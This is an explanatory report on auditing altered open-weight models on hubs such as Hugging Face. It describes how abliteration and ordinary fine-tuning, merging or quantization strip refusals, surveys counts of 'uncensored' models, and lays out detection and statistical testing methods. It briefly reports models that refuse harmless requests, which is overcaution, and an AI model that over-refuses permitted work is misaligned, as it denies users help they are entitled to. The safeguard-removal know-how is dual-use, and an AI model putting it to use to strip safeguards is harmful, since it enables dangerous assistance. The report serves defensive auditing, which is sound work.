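# Auditing Redistributed Open-Weight Models on Public Hubs, and the Role of Platform Operators

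## How open-weight models are altered and republished

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, run and change because its weights, the parameters set during training, are public. Closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT, stay on their developers' servers, and people can use them only through a service. People share open-weight models as files, mostly through hubs, which are websites that host models from many uploaders. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of models on Hugging Face, the main hub, at more than two million.

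Many open-weight models on public hubs are altered copies of models that someone else published. An uploader can change how a published model responds to harmful requests and republish it on the same hub under a new name. Auditing such a copy means checking what it is and how it behaves before someone uses it.

The check matters more for open-weight models than for closed ones because mistakes are harder to reverse. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, outside evaluators found that an update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. OpenAI cannot recall gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. If OpenAI stopped distributing the model, existing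 copies would still work.

### From developer to deployer

Many people may alter and republish the same model in turn. In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a developer first trains a chat model and uploads a checkpoint to a repository, which is the model's own page on a hub. A checkpoint is one saved set of weights, with the files needed to run it. The weights are billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how the model turns a text into a reply. While the model processes a text, it also computes activations, temporary numbers that depend on both the weights and the text.

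The weights are probably stored in a safetensors file, a format Hugging Face designed to hold only numbers and a description of them. The older pickle-based formats could also contain code that ran on the user's machine (Hugging Face, *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation*, 2026). Safetensors has since become the hub's default.

One uploader fine-tunes the model to teach mathematics, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset. Fine-tuning can change all the weights, or it can leave them unchanged and train an adapter, a small set of additional weights that users load with the original. A second uploader merges the mathematics model with another derivative of the same original that is good at programming. Merging computes new weights from those of both parents, in the simplest case by averaging them, and usually needs no further training.

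The merged model is too large for a laptop, so a third uploader quantizes it, storing each weight with fewer bits and therefore less precision. The uploader publishes the result in GGUF, a format that packs the weights and the model's metadata into a single file and, according to Hugging Face's *GGUF* documentation, supports many levels of quantization. A tutoring company, the deployer, downloads that file and builds a homework helper on it. The company has had no dealings with the developer or any of the three uploaders. The platform operator, the company that runs the hub, hosts all four repositories but made none of the models.

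Real families can be much larger. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced the declared parentage of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. In one example, IBM's language model Granite 3.1 had 146 derivatives over five generations. Eighteen of these, five fine-tunes and thirteen quantized copies, were made directly from IBM's release. All the later generations descended from two of those fine-tunes.

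Repackaged copies are widely downloaded. Longpre and colleagues found that lmstudio-community, an online community, accounted for 16.4% of downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025, more than any other uploader. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, came second with 9.6%. The study describes a new layer of intermediaries who quantize, fine-tune and repackage the original developers' models for users.

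Deployers depend largely on uploaders for information about this history. Each repository can have a model card, a text file that describes the model. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards* documentation, the uploader names the parent model or models in a field of the card, and the hub infers whether the new model is a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge or a quantized version. For quantized versions, Hugging Face recommends a separate repository that links back to the original and documents differences in performance. But Laufer and colleagues found no card for about a third of models, and derivatives tended to have shorter cards than their parents.

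The person who fine-tunes a model knows more about how it was changed than the deployer who decides whether to offer it to users. *SafeTune* (2026), a software library for measuring and repairing safety losses, is meant for the person who did the fine-tuning and describes them as best placed to do both. That seems right, since this person has the training data and the original model. But Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, describe organisations that load public checkpoints without the training recipe or the budget to redo the safety training, and must then choose whether to ship, withhold or patch them. Casper and colleagues add that when a model is modified in many stages, often in several jurisdictions, it is harder to establish who is accountable for a harm, a problem separate from what the law requires of each party.

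### Where refusal comes from

Initial training teaches a language model to continue text but doesn't teach it to turn down dangerous requests. The model learns refusal, which means declining requests it was trained to treat as harmful, in a later stage. According to *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023), the two most common techniques for this stage are instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. In instruction tuning, the developer trains the model on example requests paired with suitable responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Both techniques adjust the model's weights, so anyone who can change the weights can also undo the result.

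Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, showed how concentrated that result is. A model's activations at a given point form a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a position in a space of thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space is a particular pattern in which the numbers shift together. In each of 13 open chat models, with between 1.8 and 72 billion weights, the researchers found one direction that largely controlled refusal. They tested it both ways:

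- The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. With the direction erased from the activations, refusals fell and the models produced unsafe answers.
- With the direction added, the models refused harmless instructions. One of them declined to list the health benefits of yoga, on the ground that yoga could be dangerous.

Abliteration applies this finding by permanently editing the weights so that the model no longer produces the refusal direction. Every copy of the edited file carries the change. The method needs no retraining, and Arditi and colleagues found that it had little effect on the model's other abilities, so a deployer who tries an abliterated model on everyday tasks may notice nothing unusual. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (Hurtado, 2026) observes that abliterated versions appear within days of major releases. NPR's *These AI models are free,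 private, and will never say 'no'* reported over 6,000 of them on Hugging Face.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) complicates the single-direction account. It compared 11 sets of prompts that models decline for different reasons, from hate speech to questions too vague to answer. The corresponding directions were clearly distinct, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones. Yet strengthening any of them had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. Removing directions had less uniform effects. When the safety direction was removed, safety refusals collapsed, but the model still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were vague or beyond its abilities. This matters to auditors because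 a copy that still refuses some requests may have lost its safety refusals.

Recognising harm also appears to be separate from refusing. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reviews experiments by Zhao and colleagues in which models answered a request while still representing it internally as harmful. It also reviews work by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found whole families of directions that can control refusal. The original finding still accurately describes how easily refusal can be suppressed, but it is an incomplete account of what refusal consists of.

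### Deliberate removal and accidental loss

Abliteration and fine-tuning on harmful examples weaken refusal deliberately, but ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken it by accident. Qi and colleagues gave the first clear demonstration in 2023. They wrote 330 harmful instructions based on the usage policies of Meta and OpenAI, and had GPT-4 grade the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat received a 5 on 0.3% of the instructions. After one pass of fine-tuning on Alpaca, an ordinary collection of instructions and answers, the figure was 16.1%, compared with about 80% after training on explicitly harmful examples. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget its safety training as it learns something else, or that training for helpfulness may conflict with harmlessness.

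Newer models have the same weakness. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that adapter training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, substantially weakened the safety of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The mathematics tutor in the invented case could have lost some of its refusals at the first step.

*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that merged models may behave unsafely in ways that neither original model did. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) examines a special case, merging a chat model with the untuned base model it came from. Scores on a test of toxic output fell towards the base model's level as the base model's share of the merge grew. The study argues that this adds no new risk to the world, since the base model is already public. That may be true, but it doesn't help a deployer who thought the merged model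 behaved like the chat model.

Uploaders quantize models to compress the file, but this can also make a model refuse less often. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested six models of up to about seven billion weights, in 51 combinations of model and format. In GGUF versions at about five bits per weight or more, the refusal rate changed by less than three percentage points, as scored by the study's main automated judge. Two other popular methods, AWQ and GPTQ, store weights in four bits. In seven of 11 copies made with these methods, refusals fell by between 12 and 68 points while the measured quality of the text held steady or improved. A deployer who checked only quality would have approved all seven. The models were small and the test used single questions, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger systems, but the results are strong evidence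 against assuming that compression is harmless.

An uploader's stated purpose for a fine-tune is a poor guide to its effect on safety. Han and Takahashi compared public fine-tunes from Hugging Face with their originals on five sets of harmful or manipulative prompts. A programming model, Sushi-Coder, lost 13.5 points on their 100-point safety scale. A model named hh_harmful, built on the same original, lost 2.7, and a Llama derivative labelled "Abliterated" lost only 1.9. There may have been little left to lose, since the five sets include attempts to trick the model, on which an original with one billion weights may already do badly. Another derivative, trained to call software functions, became more reluctant in general, gaining 18.5 points on safety but losing almost 30 on its score for accepting harmless requests.

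### Four questions for an audit

"Is this model safe?" is too vague to test, but an auditor can split it into four questions and investigate each one separately with different evidence.

1. Are the files safe to load? This is ordinary software security. A malicious file can attack the deployer's computer before the model has answered anything.
2. Is the model what its uploader says it is? The parent named on a model card is a statement by the uploader. Hurtado argues that the reference model, the trusted original for any comparison, must rest on firmer proof, such as a signature from the publisher. A comparison with the wrong original can make an altered copy look untouched.
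3. Has its refusal changed? An auditor can compare its answers with those of the reference model, or use detectors that examine weights and activations. The change may be a loss or, as with the function-calling model, an excess.
4. Could it do serious harm? This concerns what the model knows and can do. A model with no refusals and little expertise may be offensive without being very dangerous, whereas a capable model that refuses reliably still has the dangerous knowledge in its weights.

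There is some direct evidence that toxicity and hazardous knowledge can change separately. In the merging study, mixing chat models with their base models changed their toxicity scores but barely changed their scores on a test of hazardous knowledge, which stayed between 60% and 62% for the Qwen model. The loss of refusals also doesn't prove bad intent. NPR quotes researchers who see legitimate uses for such models in cybersecurity and in simulating terrorist attacks, and also reports that extremists and fraudsters have taken an interest in them.

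In one of Kadadekar's copies, GPTQ quantization lowered the refusal rate of Meta's one-billion-weight Llama 3.2 by 68 points. Suppose an uploader published this copy as a safetensors file, with a card that correctly named the original and the method. The files would be safe to load and the description accurate, but the model would have lost most of its tendency to refuse. Whether it could do serious harm is uncertain, though a model this small probably contains little expert knowledge. Suppose instead that someone republished the unaltered original in a pickle file containing malicious code. That copy would match the original on every refusal test, but loading it could compromise the deployer's machine.

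## Surveys of altered models on public hubs

Nobody knows how many models on public hubs have weakened refusals, because nobody has tested them all. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of language models on Hugging Face in June 2024 at 700,000, and the time to install one at ten minutes or more. Installing them all one after another would take over 13 years.

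Researchers have counted altered models using their names, tags, model cards, configuration files and download figures. Uploaders write most of this metadata themselves, so the counts can show how many repositories advertise weakened safeguards, who publishes them and which original models they come from, but not whether the safeguards are actually weaker.

### A keyword survey of Hugging Face

In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched Hugging Face for repositories whose names, tags or cards contained any of 18 terms. Some terms, such as "uncensored", "unalign" and the stem "abliterat", refer fairly clearly to removed safeguards, while others, such as "roleplay", "unlock" and "freed", are much less specific. A script ran each search separately, removed duplicates and discarded models that don't generate text, but kept the ambiguous cases.

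By 9 September 2025 the script had found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts, or about 0.4% of all models on the hub. Together they had 43.1 million recorded downloads, though Hugging Face provided no figure for 837 of them. By comparison, one ordinary chat model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million.

The number of new repositories per month began rising in mid-2023 and grew fastest in the second half of 2024. Jumps tended to follow the release of popular original models, beginning with Meta's Llama 2 in July 2023. Sokhansanj infers that some uploaders have an established routine for altering each new model. Growth appeared to slow in 2025, perhaps because developers released fewer notable original models.

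Just over half of the repositories, 4,386, held descendants of Meta's Llama models, but uploaders were turning to other families. Qwen's share rose from 16.6% of the repositories created before March 2025 to 32.1% of those created afterwards. Over the same periods, the share of Google's Gemma rose from 4.2% to 11.9%, while that of Microsoft's Phi fell from 3.5% to 1.4%. Sokhansanj suggests that Phi's safeguards may be harder to remove, but its share would also have fallen if uploaders had lost interest in it.

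Most of these models suit home computers. The most common size was about eight billion weights, which fits on a good consumer graphics card. GGUF, a format often used for quantized copies, appeared in 53.5% of the repositories. Sokhansanj nevertheless concludes that people mainly download the unquantized versions, because repositories with a quantization label accounted for only 10.1% of downloads.

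That conclusion looks doubtful because the script treated any repository without an explicit label as unquantized. It attributed 2.76 million downloads to GGUF repositories, but one account, mradermacher, had more than 9.2 million downloads, and all seven of the account's models that Sokhansanj later tested were GGUF files. Unless the account's other repositories are very different, the script probably counted many downloads of quantized copies as downloads of full-precision models.

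The finding on concentration is more robust, because it depends only on account names and download figures. The account mradermacher hosted 18.5% of the repositories and received 21.5% of the downloads. The top five accounts received 60.6% of downloads, the top ten 76.8% and the top twenty 85.8%. An auditor with limited time could cover most of the recorded downloads by starting with those twenty. Most of these accounts appear to belong to individuals or small teams, and their owners are often hard to identify. Sokhansanj describes several of the largest as systematically converting and hosting models, so someone else with a much smaller audience may have removed the refusals.

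Sokhansanj also tested 20 of the models, which answered far more unsafe requests than five unaltered ones did. This confirms that many of the advertised alterations are real, but it doesn't validate the whole list, because the selection rules favoured models that looked altered, and 18 of the 20 have "abliterated" or "uncensored" in their names. A repository that matched only "roleplay" may hold a fiction-writing model that still refuses dangerous requests. Sokhansanj doesn't estimate how many of the 8,608 are like that.

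### Finding models that carry no label

A keyword search misses an altered model if the uploader doesn't advertise the change. Lin and colleagues looked for such models through related models. The model card for ToxicHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, for example, gave no information about safeguards but named a training dataset, toxic-dpo-v0.1, that contains harmful content. A reader who knows the dataset can guess how the model will behave. In the researchers' tests, the model answered about 93% of harmful requests.

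They automated this kind of guess in a program called UFinder, which works in three steps:

1. It draws a graph, a network in which every model and every dataset is a point. An arrow joins two points if someone made one from the other, for instance by fine-tuning, merging, compressing or copying a model, or by using a model to generate a dataset. The program takes these relations from model cards and configuration files.
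2. It converts each point's description and stated parentage into a list of 4,096 numbers that roughly represents the meaning of the text.
3. A neural network combines the numbers of neighbouring points and uses the result to label each model "censored" or "uncensored". Datasets receive one of three labels: censored, toxic, or "de-aligned", which means that someone has removed the refusals and ethical comments.

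The combination in the third step is a weighted sum. For a model v with neighbours u, the network computes

h′(v) = Σ α(v, u) · W · h(u)

Here h(u) is the neighbour's list of numbers, W is a table of values that the network learns, and α(v, u) is an attention score that sets how much the neighbour counts. Each model's scores add up to 1. A toxic training dataset can therefore count more than a harmless one if this helped the network label its training examples correctly.

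Those examples were 1,218 uncensored models, 1,218 censored ones and 171 datasets. The researchers repeatedly trained the network on four-fifths of them and tested it on the rest. UFinder labelled 98.9% of the models correctly. A keyword search of the same metadata achieved 74.2%, and a large language model judging the metadata achieved 85.4%. A simpler method of passing labels along the arrows reached 87.0%, so the graph alone doesn't explain UFinder's result. The text of the descriptions probably contributed a good deal.

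UFinder would probably do worse on the models that are hardest to find. The uncensored examples came from a directory of uncensored models and from repositories tagged as uncensored, while the censored examples came from companies and non-profits that described their own safety training. An official Meta release is fairly easy to tell from a hobbyist's openly uncensored model, but a hobbyist's fine-tune with a neutral description is much harder to judge. The researchers also labelled the models from their descriptions without testing them, so a false description would have produced a wrong label.

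Lin and colleagues applied UFinder to only 17,104 models on the hub, and had found 15,732 of these by searching for 15 terms such as "uncensored", "NSFW" and "lewd". The graph left out any altered model that matched none of these terms and was not listed in their other sources. UFinder labelled 11,598 of the models uncensored. It arguably helped most by sorting search results more accurately, and it discovered hidden models only to a limited extent.

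The method's mistakes show how much it depends on what uploaders write. It wrongly flagged Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, whose model card includes a disclaimer about unpredictable output. It missed OrpoLlama-3-8B-instruct-uncensored, which has "uncensored" in its name but had no description and listed no related models. A keyword search would have caught it, so using both methods makes sense.

The researchers checked the results by sending 55 harmful requests to each of 106 models, and report that all 84 supposedly uncensored ones were in fact uncensored. The team drew 12 models from each of four methods of alteration and then added the models' parents, so this wasn't a simple random sample. The check is good evidence that most of the flagged models answer harmful requests, but it provides little evidence about how many such models UFinder missed.

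"Uncensored" is also a broader category than "altered", because Lin and colleagues include models that never had proper safeguards. The most downloaded model on their list, with almost 20 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, which the French developer Mistral released without moderation mechanisms. Seven of the ten most downloaded models are original releases from Mistral or the research group EleutherAI. Together they account for about 40% of the roughly 179 million downloads implied by the study's average. Deployers should know that such models may answer harmful requests, but nobody has tampered with them, so a comparison with the original would find no difference.

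### The counts of 2026

More recent figures come from journalism. In May 2026, NPR counted over 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face, compared with about 600 in 2024. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the publication Transformer, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported that the hub had more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" in July.

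The last of those tags refers to Heretic, a free tool that automates abliteration. Its developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, told the Financial Times that people had used it to make over 3,500 "decensored" models since its release in 2025, and that these had been downloaded 13 million times. The Irish Times also published the investigation, as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026).

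| Count | Date | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11,598 | July 2025 | Models that a program labelled uncensored, including originals that never had safeguards | Lin and colleagues |
| 8,608 | September 2025 | Repositories with any of 18 terms in the name, tags or card | Sokhansanj |
| Over 3,500 | May 2026 | Models made with Heretic since its release, according to its developer | The Irish Times |
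| Over 6,000 | May 2026 | Models listed as abliterated | NPR |
| Over 6,500 | July 2026 | Models with any of three tags | Stokel-Walker |

The number of altered models almost certainly rose after 2025, even though the table shows lower totals for later years. The 2025 totals are higher because the researchers used more search terms, searched more of each repository or, in one case, included unaltered originals.

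The two totals from mid-2026 are also hard to reconcile. If NPR and Stokel-Walker had counted in the same way, adding two more labels and waiting two months would have added only about 500 models. It is more likely that one count covers only tags and the other also covers names, but neither article gives its method.

Heretic performs abliteration, so many of the models made with it are presumably also among the 6,000 abliterated models, and adding the two figures would count them twice. Weidmann's total is cumulative, so it could include models that their uploaders have since deleted. He developed the tool and advocates unrestricted models, and the article doesn't explain how he arrived at either number, so the 13 million downloads are best treated as an informed claim about scale.

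NPR's tenfold increase is the best evidence of growth in 2026, since it compares the same label at two dates. Part of the increase probably reflects a change of technique and vocabulary. The research behind abliteration dates from 2024, so few models could have carried the name that year, and people who wanted an uncensored model before then had to fine-tune one. NPR also cites research by NCITE (2026), a US counterterrorism research centre, which found that abliterated models on Hugging Face now outnumber those altered in other ways. The total number of altered models may therefore have grown much less than tenfold.

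### Labels, copies and downloads

Labels can be misleading. In Han and Takahashi's tests, a programming model lost far more of its safety than a model labelled "Abliterated". Hugging Face's own warning label, "Not-For-All-Audiences", is no more reliable. Lin and colleagues found it on only 16.5% of the models they had identified as uncensored.

Accidental loss of refusals is an even bigger gap in the surveys. Someone who fine-tunes a model on school mathematics, or quantizes it with a method that weakens refusals, may not know that the model now refuses less. The uploader will not use a word like "uncensored", and both the parent model and the training data will look harmless. A keyword search will miss this model, and UFinder, which classifies models largely by their relatives, is likely to label it censored. The surveys therefore mostly count deliberate and openly declared alterations.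 Lin and colleagues call their total a lower bound because developers can also conceal or misstate what they did.

Repeated copies, by contrast, inflate the totals. Lin and colleagues found that 8,647 of their 11,598 models, or 74.5%, were compressed versions, nearly all of them quantized, which leaves about 2,950 others. They classed quantized copies of abliterated models as compressed, so they counted only 548 models as direct products of abliteration. Abliteration can therefore look rare or common depending on how a researcher treats copies.

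The right total depends on the purpose. To estimate how often people remove safeguards, a researcher should count each altered model once, however many quantized versions exist. To assess what deployers might download, every copy should be counted, including those on other hubs. Quantized versions matter here because Kadadekar's experiments showed that quantization can itself change how often a model refuses. Lin and colleagues found 3,826 of the models they studied, about a third, on at least one of five other platforms, mostly OpenCSG and ModelScope.

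Downloads are a poor measure of the number of users. Sokhansanj explains that Hugging Face counts downloads for each repository and doesn't publish figures for individual users. Someone who runs a model on a new cloud server each day may download it every day. Hugging Face also doesn't count use through a company that has already downloaded a model and offers it online. Sokhansanj considers this a small problem for uncensored models, having found only one uncensored model among 529 on OpenRouter, a large service that offers models from many companies.

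Lin and colleagues found more of this hidden use by looking at applications. They identified 52 web services running on 98 of the uncensored models. One was Muah.AI, an erotic role-play service with more than 14,000 active users, which had renamed two models from Hugging Face so that customers couldn't easily tell what they were using. A single download of each model could in principle have served all of those users. The researchers also found 229 open-source projects on GitHub that used models from their list. They judged 14 of these malicious. Most of the rest were tools with harmless purposes that people could run on their own computers.

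## Testing a checkpoint by its answers

A model's name, card and lineage may not show that it has stopped refusing harmful requests. An auditor therefore has to run the model, send it harmful requests and measure the share it answers, called the compliance rate. This rate means little by itself because ordinary models also answer some requests that a tester considers harmful, so the auditor sends the same requests to the reference model and compares the two rates.

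### Running the test

The tutoring company in the earlier example could test its downloaded homework helper in five steps:

1. Choose harmful requests. The set should cover several kinds of harm, with enough requests of each kind to give a separate result.
2. Choose harmless requests, including some that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen program. They reveal a model that refuses too much.
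3. Run the candidate and the reference model under the same settings, and record the settings so that others can repeat the test.
4. Label every answer as a refusal or as compliance. A guard model, a separate model that classifies answers, usually does most of this work, and a person checks a sample.
5. Compare the two compliance rates for each kind of harm as well as overall.

Public test sets make results easy to compare across studies, but whoever altered a model may have trained it on those sets. Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* avoided the best-known sets for this reason. Instead, DeepSeek R1 drafted new requests, and Sokhansanj revised them by hand.

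The harmless requests also protect against a scoring problem. Sokhansanj counted error messages and nonsense as refusals, so a completely broken model would have looked perfectly safe. Only about 3% of the altered models' answers were errors or nonsense, so the rule had little effect on the results. An auditor would notice a broken model because it would also fail to answer the harmless requests.

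The settings in the third step include the system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's first message. Han and Takahashi gave every model the same system prompt, which told it to refuse unsafe requests politely. This made the comparison fair, but it could hide the loss of a model's refusals. A model that refuses only when told to would pass such a test and then fail in a homework helper whose system prompt covers only algebra. The company should run both models with the system prompt it intends to use.

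Another setting, temperature, controls how randomly the model chooses its words. At 0.7, the temperature Sokhansanj used, a model may refuse a request on one run and answer it on the next, so each request is worth running several times.

### Labelling the answers

An inaccurate guard model can make the results of a careful test wrong. Sokhansanj labelled 300 answers by hand and compared the labels with those of five language models. On whether an answer complied, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B agreed with the hand labels 68.3% of the time, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b 94.3%, and GPT-5 99.7%. One person made all the hand labels, so these figures measure agreement with a single reader.

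Han and Takahashi labelled each answer by majority vote of three smaller guard models. All three agreed on only 22.4% of 275,966 answers from models that already carried the paper's safety patch. Three people choosing between refusal and compliance by tossing a coin would all agree 25% of the time. Probably one guard model tended to label answers as refusals and another tended to label them as compliance. Replacing the majority vote with a single guard model sometimes turned an average safety gain into a loss.

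Some labels were clearly doubtful. The majority counted one answer as compliance although it opened with an apology and a statement that the model could not assist. It counted another as a refusal although that answer opened with a list of ways to make an attack more efficient. Han and Takahashi therefore use their percentages to show the direction of a change rather than its exact size. Hurtado's study of abliterated checkpoints also measured how well guard models agree with each other.

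The tutoring company can check the guard model by labeling a few dozen answers from each model itself and comparing its labels with the guard model's. Labeling errors that affect both models equally tend to shrink the difference between them, but errors that affect one model more can create a difference. For instance, the guard model might mistake the candidate's chattier refusals for compliance.

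### A worked comparison

Suppose the company sends 200 harmful requests to both models, 50 for each of four kinds of harm. The counts below are invented.

| Kind of harm | Requests | Reference answered | Candidate answered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 50 | 1 | 3 | 4 points |
| Self-harm | 50 | 1 | 2 | 2 points |
| Fraud | 50 | 2 | 12 | 20 points |
| Hacking | 50 | 4 | 19 | 30 points |
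| All | 200 | 8 (4%) | 36 (18%) | 14 points |

The candidate's compliance rate is 14 points higher, but another 200 requests would have given a somewhat different figure. A confidence interval shows how much the result might vary. Because both models received the same requests, the company can use the cases in which they behaved differently. Say the candidate answered 31 requests that the reference refused (b), and the reference answered 3 that the candidate refused (c). Both answered the same 5 others. With n requests in total, the difference and its standard error are

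d = (b − c) / n = (31 − 3) / 200 = 0.14

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = √(34 − 3.92) / 200 ≈ 0.027

The 95% confidence interval, d ± 1.96 × SE, runs from about 9 to 19 points, so chance in the choice of requests is a poor explanation for the increase.

The results for single kinds of harm are less precise. If the candidate answered 16 hacking requests that the reference refused, and the reference answered 1 that the candidate refused, the interval for hacking runs from about 16 to 44 points. If the counts for violence were 3 and 1, its interval runs from about −4 to 12 points. The company has found a large drop in refusals on hacking but learned little about violence. Even if the candidate had refused all 50 requests about violence, its true compliance rate could have been as high as 6%.

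Before testing a model, a company can set the largest increase it would accept, say five points, and approve the model only if the whole interval lies below that limit. Failing to find a difference is not enough for approval. Fifty requests are barely enough for this test, because if each model answered just one request that the other refused, the interval would reach 5.5 points in either direction.

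The calculation also assumes that the requests resemble a random sample of what users might ask. Fifty rewordings of one question about phishing would give a narrow interval but little information about fraud. The interval does not account for mistakes by the guard model either.

Finally, suppose the reference refused 3 of 100 harmless requests and the candidate refused 4. The candidate works and isn't noticeably more cautious. The company can conclude that the candidate has lost refusals, mainly about fraud and hacking, but it can't tell from this test whether someone removed them deliberately or quantization weakened them.

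### Models advertised as uncensored

Real tests of deliberately altered models show a much larger effect. Sokhansanj sent 50 requests to 20 altered models and five unaltered ones. The altered models complied at least partially with 80.0% of requests on average, compared with 19.2% for the unaltered ones.

The unaltered models' average compliance rate of 19.2% overstates how often they gave dangerous help. Many of the requests tested European or Chinese rules, and one asked for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty, which few deployers outside China would object to. On requests for plainly harmful instructions, such as a script for a phishing attack, the unaltered models almost never complied, while the altered ones complied more than 75% of the time. One unaltered model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, also raised the average by complying with 39% of all requests. The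 other four averaged about 14%.

The comparison was between two groups, not between each altered model and its own original. Judging by their names, only four of the 20 altered models had a direct parent among the five unaltered ones, so part of the gap could reflect differences between model families. Those differences seem unlikely to account for 61 points, especially since the unaltered models came from several families and all complied far less than the altered average.

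The differences among the altered models are less certain. With 50 requests, a compliance rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so models a few places apart in the ranking may not differ in compliance. Sokhansanj found no consistent relation between compliance and size. The sixth most compliant model had about 14 billion weights, fewer than many models that refused more often, and the second most compliant was a copy quantized to about five bits per weight.

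The most compliant model was a merge that refused less often than one of its source models. An auditor who has tested a merge's source models still has to test the merge.

### Ordinary fine-tunes

Models advertised as uncensored are easy to assess because their uploaders have already announced the result. Before applying their patch, Han and Takahashi tested 12 public models whose uploaders mostly had other aims. The models were related to two small originals, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B. On a 100-point safety scale, the eight in the Llama group scored 4.9 points lower on average than their original, while the four in the Qwen group scored 0.7 points higher than theirs. A one-point loss means roughly one more unsafe response per hundred harmful or manipulative prompts.

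The Llama average is a poor estimate of unintended loss because it includes an abliterated model and Meta's untuned base model, which never had refusal training. The base model scored 17.5 points below the chat model.

Two other models in the group, Aegis-SFT-DPO and code-instruct, may come from that base rather than from the chat model. In the layer that Han and Takahashi compared, the weights of all three differ from the chat model's by 18.3%, while the other five differ by 0.9% to 3.8%. If the two models descend from the base, they never had the chat model's refusals. Whether they lost or gained safety then depends on the reference model, since they appear to have lost 14 and 3 points respectively against the chat model but would have gained 3 and 14 against the base.

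Excluding those three, the abliterated model, and a Qwen model trained on harmful examples leaves seven ordinary fine-tunes. Four became less safe, by 1.1, 2.0, 5.7 and 13.5 points, and three became safer, by 0.5, 6.2 and 18.5 points. Given how often the guard models disagreed, the changes of a point or two probably mean nothing. Sushi-Coder's 13.5-point loss is the clearest sign of unintended damage. These seven results suggest that ordinary fine-tuning sometimes makes a model much less safe but can also leave its safety unchanged or improve it, and that a deployer can't tell which has happened without testing the model.

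Han and Takahashi's averages describe the models they selected and can't be generalized to Hugging Face as a whole. In January 2026 they collected 2,688 derivatives of four popular small models. They used a keyword search to keep 1,298 whose cards mentioned fine-tuning or safety, then used a language model to check whether each card documented the task, the training method, the dataset and any safety measures. Only 147 cards documented anything about safety. The researchers picked a varied set by hand from the better-documented models, deliberately including some whose makers had removed refusals, and later dropped two of the four families. Models with no card, which are common, could not be selected.

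Other changes were more consistent than the loss of safety. All four Qwen derivatives accepted fewer harmless requests than the original, with an average drop of 20 points. A homework helper with that fault might refuse to discuss the chemistry of explosives in a lesson on the First World War.

Han and Takahashi also tested four derivatives of each of two larger models. The derivatives of Llama-3.1-8B scored 1.4 points higher than the original on general safety but 8.4 points lower on refusing to help with cyberattacks. A single safety score would have been misleading, which is a good reason to report each kind of harm separately.

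### Willingness and ability

A compliance rate measures how often a model answers requests, not whether the answers would work. A guard model that checks only for refusals will count an answer as compliant even if its instructions are wrong from the first line.

To measure ability, a tester sets tasks with a checkable result, such as answering biology exam questions or breaking into a program on an isolated computer. A model that refuses a task scores zero on it, however able it is. *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, a set of testing tools from the research organisation FAR.AI, therefore tests a model both with its safeguards intact and with them removed. It defines the safety gap as the difference in dangerous capabilities between the two versions. If a model solves 5% of the tasks with its safeguards and 30% without them, the gap is 25 points. If it solves 5% both times, the gap is zero because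 the safeguards did not lower its score.

FAR.AI applied the tools to Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 405 billion weights, and measured knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber attacks. The gap was wider for larger models. Sokhansanj found that size made little difference to how often altered models complied. These results are compatible, because removing refusals can make a small model comply about as often as a large one, but the large one has more knowledge that could help an attacker. An auditor with many altered copies to review should therefore start with those of the most capable originals, even if smaller copies comply more often.

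The models in FAR.AI's study are now well behind the best open-weight ones. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, September 2026) examined GLM-5.3, a much stronger model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai. The researchers, who work at Zhipu's competitor Anthropic, compared it with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations because it could build cyberattacks.

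*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) compares GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview on two tests. In the first, the models had to turn a known flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into a complete, working attack. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. If the attempts were independent, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. On the second test, which used other open-source software, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of the tasks and Mythos Preview in 6%. GLM-5.2, the previous version, scored zero.

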